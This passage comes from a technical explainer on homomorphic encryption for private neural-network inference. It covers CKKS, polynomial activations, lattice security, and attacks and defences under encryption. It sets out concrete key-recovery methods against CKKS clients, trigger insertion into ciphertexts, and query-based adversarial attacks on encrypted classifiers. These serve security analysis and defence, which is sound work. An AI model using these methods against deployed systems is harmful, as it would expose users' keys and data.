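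Each multiplication also uses up some of the modulus $q$. CKKS divides the product by 100 to restore the original scale, which leaves about 1,507 but also shrinks the modulus from 1,000,000 to 10,000. Multiplying by another encrypted 3 would give about 455,000, which is too big for the new modulus, so the client would decrypt a meaningless remainder. The toy scheme therefore can't do two multiplications in a row. Real schemes start with a far larger $q$ and allow more. When a ciphertext reaches the limit, the server can refresh it by bootstrapping, which is slow. Baruch, Drucker and colleagues (2023) make avoiding bootstrapping a main goal of their network design in *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption*.

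### Replacing activation functions with polynomials

Addition and multiplication are enough for any computation on encrypted bits. Buterin notes in *Introduction to Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that for bits $x$ and $y$, "$x$ and $y$" is $xy$ and "not $x$" is $1 - x$. But CKKS encrypts each real number as a unit, and the server can't access its individual bits. The server can compute only polynomials by adding and multiplying such numbers.

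Most networks also need activation functions that are not polynomials. The commonest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and a server that cannot see whether a number is negative cannot do this directly. Designers therefore substitute a polynomial, sometimes simply $x^2$. Elkhatib, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPoly-HE*, let training choose the coefficients. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the result was

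$$0.2339x^2 + 1.1185x - 0.0533,$$

and the network reached 85.93% accuracy. This polynomial looks little like ReLU. It turns −10 into about 12, where ReLU gives 0. The network can get used to that during training, but large values are a problem, because each layer squares what the previous one has already squared. Elkhatib and colleagues clip each input to a fixed range before applying the polynomial. Clipping isn't a polynomial either, though, so a CKKS server could only approximate it.

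Baruch and colleagues instead control the range during training, by adding a penalty for large inputs to an ordinary network's activation functions. They then measure the remaining range, fit a polynomial for each layer over it, and train a little longer to recover lost accuracy. A narrow range allows a low-degree polynomial, which needs fewer multiplications in a row. They used this method to train polynomial versions of large image classifiers on ImageNet, where earlier attempts had mostly failed.

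### Learning with errors

The security of these schemes rests on a problem called learning with errors. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) states it as finding a secret list of numbers $s$, given a random table $A$ and a list $b$ such that

$$s^{\top}A + e^{\top} = b^{\top} \mod q,$$

where the entries of $e$ are small and unknown. Each column of $A$ provides one equation about $s$.

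Without the errors, an attacker with enough equations could solve them by elimination, the same method that would recover the secret matrix from known images in some image-scrambling schemes. Elimination adds and subtracts multiples of the equations, so small errors in each equation grow with every step until they hide the answer.

The encryption relies on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell the numbers in $b$ from random ones. If that is right, adding a message to them hides it. The client also draws a new $a$ and $e$ each time, so the same photograph encrypts differently. Together, these properties give chosen-plaintext security, which no keyed shuffle has. Years of failed attacks support the assumption, but nobody has proved it.

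The schemes used for neural networks, including CKKS, rely on ring learning with errors, a structured version of the problem. It replaces the random table with one built from polynomials, so a short list of coefficients determines the whole table. This makes keys smaller and arithmetic faster, but it also gives attackers a regularity to exploit.

### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical objects behind learning with errors, reporting results found with unreleased Claude models. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains the main result, a quantum algorithm that exploits the ring structure to make structured lattices easier to break than unstructured ones of similar size. The advantage appears only when the ring's degree, the number of coefficients in each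 polynomial, is extremely large. The algorithm does not in practice threaten the encryption and signature standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. Reviewers quoted in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said the attack would need at least $2^{1000}$ quantum bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

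Homomorphic encryption uses rings of the same family but with higher degrees, commonly 4,096 to 65,536 in CKKS experiments. Ryan's assessment concerns the NIST standards and doesn't establish what resources the algorithm would need at these sizes. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that a group of outside cryptographers reviewed the papers and found that scaling up the standards in a certain way would raise their quantum security much more slowly than people had believed. The group also expects improvements to the attack soon. Designers of homomorphic encryption therefore seem to have more reason than most to follow this work, though a computer that could run the present version of the attack is physically out of reach.

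In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raise it in unstructured ones. Unstructured schemes are much less efficient, which matters more for homomorphic encryption than for encryption in a web browser. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, asked researchers to find other foundations for computing on encrypted data, "at least as a backup", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

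Other recent scares have less bearing on these schemes. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. HAWK uses lattices but does not rely on learning with errors. A 2024 paper announced a quantum attack on lattice problems, but according to Schneier's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, two researchers independently found a fatal mistake in it after eight days.

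### Adversarial examples and triggers under encryption

If the assumption holds, a server that follows the protocol learns nothing about the photograph except the size of the data. *EI-DDLGN* (2026), a recent system for encrypted inference, offers this guarantee against an "honest-but-curious" server, one that computes correctly but tries to learn whatever it can. It also keeps the answer secret from the server but is not designed to hide the model from the client.

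The promise does not extend to what the network does with the input. Write $f$ for the network with its polynomial activations. If someone has added an alteration $\delta$ to the photograph $x$, the client ends up with

$$\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Eval}(f, \mathrm{Enc}(x+\delta))\big) = f(x+\delta) + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the small error left over from the encryption and the approximate arithmetic. In a usable system, $\eta$ is nearly always much smaller than the gap between the top two scores. The client therefore gets the class that $f$ would have given without encryption, and an alteration that fools $f$ also fools the encrypted system. In the toy scheme, raising the neuron's first input from 3 to 3.1 raises its output from 26 to 26.2, with or without encryption.

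The same argument applies to trojans. If $\delta$ adds a trigger to the picture, the encrypted network computes its answer to the triggered picture, and the trojan activates as usual. A scheme that blocked the trojan would violate correctness, the requirement that decryption gives the right result.

The switch to polynomials might affect an attack. An adversarial example designed for the original network may fail against the converted one, and a trojan in a downloaded network has to survive the extra training that Baruch and colleagues' method requires. In experiments, ordinary retraining has had mixed success in removing trojans. The conversion would have the same effect on an attack if the owner ran the converted network without encryption.

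Encryption also takes away some defences, because the server cannot inspect incoming pictures for stickers or suspicious noise. It could run a detector on the ciphertext, but the result would be encrypted too. The server could multiply the network's scores by that result, so that a flagged picture returns only zeros, but this requires a detector made of polynomials and adds to an already slow computation. A client who worries about stickers on road signs can check or clean the picture before encrypting it, but this does not protect the server when the client is the attacker.

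### Attacks by the client: PNet-Attack, RPNet and RobPI

*Audit and Improve Robustness of Private Neural Networks on Encrypted Data* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested adversarial examples against networks that run on encrypted inputs. (This Xue is not the one who surveyed model locks.) The attacker is a client who encrypts an altered image, sends it, decrypts the returned scores and uses them to adjust the image. The server handles only ciphertexts. Each query takes about a thousand times as long as on an ordinary network, so the attacker wants to use few queries.

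PNet-Attack represents the image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. Starting with the coarsest, it tries adding a little of each pattern, then subtracting it, and keeps whichever change lowers the correct class's score. It takes larger steps for coarse patterns, which tend to affect the answer more. On CIFAR-10, it made the network give a chosen wrong answer for 94.22% of images, using 201.5 queries on average. The Square attack succeeded on 71.56% with 301.6 queries, and SimBA-DCT, another standard attack, on 73.98% with 302.4.

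According to the paper's abstract, PNet-Attack needs at least 2.5 times fewer queries than earlier attacks, but these averages show a reduction of only a third. The larger figure may refer to the number needed to reach the same success rate. The alterations were also large, with an average overall size of 4.87, compared with the limit of 0.5 in Rusu and colleagues' L2 tests. If both measure pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, an alteration of 4.87 spread evenly would change every value by about 22/255. The experiments show that a client can attack an encrypted network through queries, but not that tiny alterations are enough.

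The defence, RPNet, adds random noise to the scores before the server returns them. The server can do this without decrypting anything, by encoding the noise in the same way as the scores. Earlier defences had added noise to the input, but Xue and colleagues found that square activations shrink small noise as it passes through the network. The noise is meant to mislead the attacker about which changes help. If a change really shifts a score by $A$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the attacker sees the shift go the wrong way with probability

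$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{|A|}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, a standard function in statistics. Xue and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.1$. A shift of 0.05 then looks reversed about 36% of the time, while the correct class usually leads by more than 0.5 and keeps its place.

*RobPI*, the 2026 follow-up by Xue, Zheng and Lou, presents largely the same attack and defence with the same main figures. It sets out the threat model more explicitly, with a server that follows the protocol and a client that may do anything. In its example, an ordinary user of a face-recognition lock looks for an alteration to their input that gets them accepted as an administrator. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, where higher percentages in the last two columns mean a better defence.

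| Defence | Clean accuracy | Chosen wrong answer: attacks that failed | Any wrong answer: attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the input | 72.86% | 39.22% | 2.03% |
| Noise in the input and in training | 73.71% | 56.33% | 10.39% |
| Adversarial training | 67.88% | 86.20% | 49.08% |
| Noise in the scores | 74.10% | 88.04% | 56.17% |
| Noise in the scores and in training | 74.55% | 91.88% | 63.36% |

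With the defence in place, 91.88% of attacks failed when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, but more than a third succeeded when any wrong answer would do. Both papers describe the 91.88% failure rate as a cut of about 92% in attack success.

As with the random ensembles of keyed networks, an attacker can reduce the noise by repeating queries and averaging the replies. For the shift of 0.05, averaging nine replies lowers the chance of being misled from 36% to 14%. Xue, Zheng and Lou tried averaging up to five replies, with a total budget of about 300 queries. Averaging three replies lowered the defence's success from 91.88% to 83.52%. Averaging five raised it again to 91.98%, because the attacker could then try only about 60 changes per image. The test therefore doesn't show how well the noise protects against an attacker who can make many more queries.

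Their main remedy is noise with an average of 3 instead of 0, which they report raised the defence's success to 90.74%. It is hard to see why the higher average should help, since an attacker compares one reply with the next and a constant added to both cancels out. Noise in the scores would also do little against an attacker who computes alterations on another network and submits them without any search, as in the transfer attacks on keyed shuffles. Neither paper tests such attacks. The noise does not depend on encryption, so a server could also add it to the scores of an ordinary classifier.

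### Ciphertexts that anyone can alter

The server has to be able to turn an encryption of one message into an encryption of another, since that is how it computes. Anyone else who gets hold of the ciphertext can do the same. In the toy scheme, adding 10 to $b$ changes the decrypted 3.02 to 3.12. Someone who intercepts an encrypted photograph could even insert a trigger without seeing the picture. If $c$ is the ciphertext, $t$ holds the trigger's pixel values, and the mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger belongs and 0 elsewhere, then

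$$(1-m)\odot c + m \odot t$$

encrypts the same photograph with the trigger in place. Sending the ciphertext over an authenticated connection stops outsiders from doing this, but it cannot stop the server.

No fully homomorphic scheme is secure against an attacker who may have other ciphertexts decrypted. This is a stronger test than the chosen-plaintext game. *GKS Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) gives a short proof. The attacker adds an encryption of zero to the ciphertext they want to read. The result is a different ciphertext of the same message, so the attacker may have it decrypted and so learn the message.

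Decrypting a malicious ciphertext can also expose the key. Suppose the server in the toy scheme returns the pair $(999{,}900,\ 0)$. Since 999,900 is equivalent to −100 modulo 1,000,000, the client computes $0 + 100s = 32{,}100$ and divides by 100 to get 321, which is the secret key. A client who sent this result back to the server would reveal the key. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) demonstrated a similar attack on Microsoft's SEAL library, recovering a key for the BFV scheme with a single decryption.

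Even a client who never shows anyone the answer can leak the key. A client program might check that the scores lie in a sensible range and ask the server to try again if they don't. Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, recovered complete keys from these reactions alone. In the simplest version of the idea, the server guesses that the key is $u$ and returns $(a + t,\ b + ut)$ for some large $t$. Decryption gives

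$$(b + ut) - (a + t)s = (b - as) + t(u - s).$$

If the guess is right, the last term vanishes and the client accepts the result. If it is wrong, the result is usually far out of range and the client complains.

Guessing the whole key this way would be infeasible, since each of its thousands of entries can be −1, 0 or 1. Bian and colleagues instead used the public keys to build ciphertexts that test one entry at a time. One query per entry shows whether it is zero, and each nonzero entry takes one more to find its sign. A key with 4,096 entries took about 6,800 queries and 30 seconds, and one with 65,536 entries took about 109,000 queries and a little over two hours. The attack worked every time. It relies on the client letting the server see whether the client accepted the result. It does not break learning with errors, and the scheme still has chosen-plaintext security.

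### Sharing approximate results

Approximate schemes carry another risk, even when the server is honest. Suppose the client decrypts the second number in the toy example and publishes it as 4.99. Anyone with the ciphertext can subtract 499 from 641,772, which leaves

$$641{,}273 = 5{,}113\,s \mod 1{,}000{,}000.$$

This equation has no error, and its only solution is $s = 321$. The published value contained the encryption error, which was the only thing that made the equation hard to solve. Li and Micciancio described this attack on CKKS in 2021.

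They also defined a stricter security game, called IND-CPA-D, to cover it. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) sets out the rules, which extend the chosen-plaintext game. The attacker can also ask the challenger to compute on the ciphertexts and to decrypt a result, but the challenger decrypts it only if the result would be the same whichever message of each pair had been encrypted. If decryption were exact, the attacker would learn nothing new from this, but with CKKS the attacker gets the result plus its error, which can be enough to recover the key.

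This attack matters when a hospital sends decrypted results back to the company that computed them, or when several data owners train a model together and share what they decrypt. It doesn't affect the owner of a photograph who keeps the scores private.

The standard remedy is to add fresh noise before releasing a result, to hide the original error. OpenFHE, a widely used library, offers this, but *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) explains that attackers can get around it when a client sets the noise for one computation and then runs another. Choosing the amount of noise is also difficult. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) cites a recommendation of $2^{64}$ times the size of the error being hidden, which requires a larger modulus and slows computation. The implementation of *HE-OFT* (2026), a system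 for fine-tuning a shared model, adds noise at only eight times the error of a fresh encryption. Averaging 64 independent releases of the same result would reduce the added noise to the size of that error, and the paper acknowledges that repeated queries can lead to key recovery.

*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) reports that researchers have recovered keys from several mainstream libraries for exact schemes too, and have proposed countermeasures. These schemes normally round the error away, and had seemed immune until recently.

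### Proofs of correct computation

Homomorphic encryption does not force the server to run the agreed network. The server could run a cheaper one to save money, or ignore the input, encrypt a made-up answer such as "healthy" with the client's public key and return that. The client would decrypt the answer without noticing the substitution. *EI-DDLGN* assumes that the server computes correctly, which excludes both cases.

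Proofs of correct computation address this problem separately. The server first publishes a commitment to the network, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each encrypted result, it sends a proof that it computed the result by running that network on the client's ciphertext. Checking the proof takes the client much less work than repeating the computation. A client that decrypts only results with a valid proof would also be safe from the key-recovery ciphertexts above, since they do not come from the agreed computation. Bian and colleagues likewise say that their attack does not cover systems that accept only legitimately computed ciphertexts.

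Such a proof would not help against adversarial examples or trojans. It shows that the server ran the agreed network correctly, even if that network contains a trojan. Producing the proof also requires more computation, and encrypted inference is already slow.

### The cost of encrypted inference

In 2021, Kariyappa and colleagues reported that encrypted inference was 100,000 to 1,000,000 times slower than ordinary inference. By 2023, Baruch and colleagues could classify encrypted ImageNet images with large networks in minutes. *Fortytwo* (2025) reports that ResNet-20, a very small network, takes seconds to minutes to process one encrypted image, compared with microseconds for an unencrypted one, but does not name the hardware.

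Some recent figures look much better because they cover only part of the network. On an Intel Core i9-14900HX laptop processor, Elkhatib and colleagues measured 0.67 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image on ResNet-18 and about 0.01 seconds on a mid-sized vision transformer. The ResNet timing includes only encryption, decryption, one polynomial and the final layer. The transformer processes the image unencrypted until just before the last step. If the server runs the unencrypted part, it has access to the image. If the client runs it, the client needs nearly the whole model and does almost all the computation itself.

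Ciphertexts are also large. With the smaller of Elkhatib and colleagues' settings, one ciphertext holds up to 4,096 numbers, enough for a CIFAR-10 picture, but takes up a few hundred kilobytes, compared with about 3 kilobytes for the picture itself. A keyed shuffle rearranges the same picture's 3,072 values in well under a millisecond, leaves the picture the same size, and lets the network run at full speed.

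Language models are even harder to run on encrypted inputs because they are transformers, whose many layers require long chains of multiplications. Elkhatib and colleagues note that most private vision transformers use multi-party computation for this reason. It splits the data into shares, as PermLLM does for some steps. In tests by Thomas and colleagues, the multi-party protocol Puma took 74 seconds to run BERT-Large once over 128 tokens. BERT-Large is tiny by current standards, and a model that writes text needs another pass for every token of its reply.
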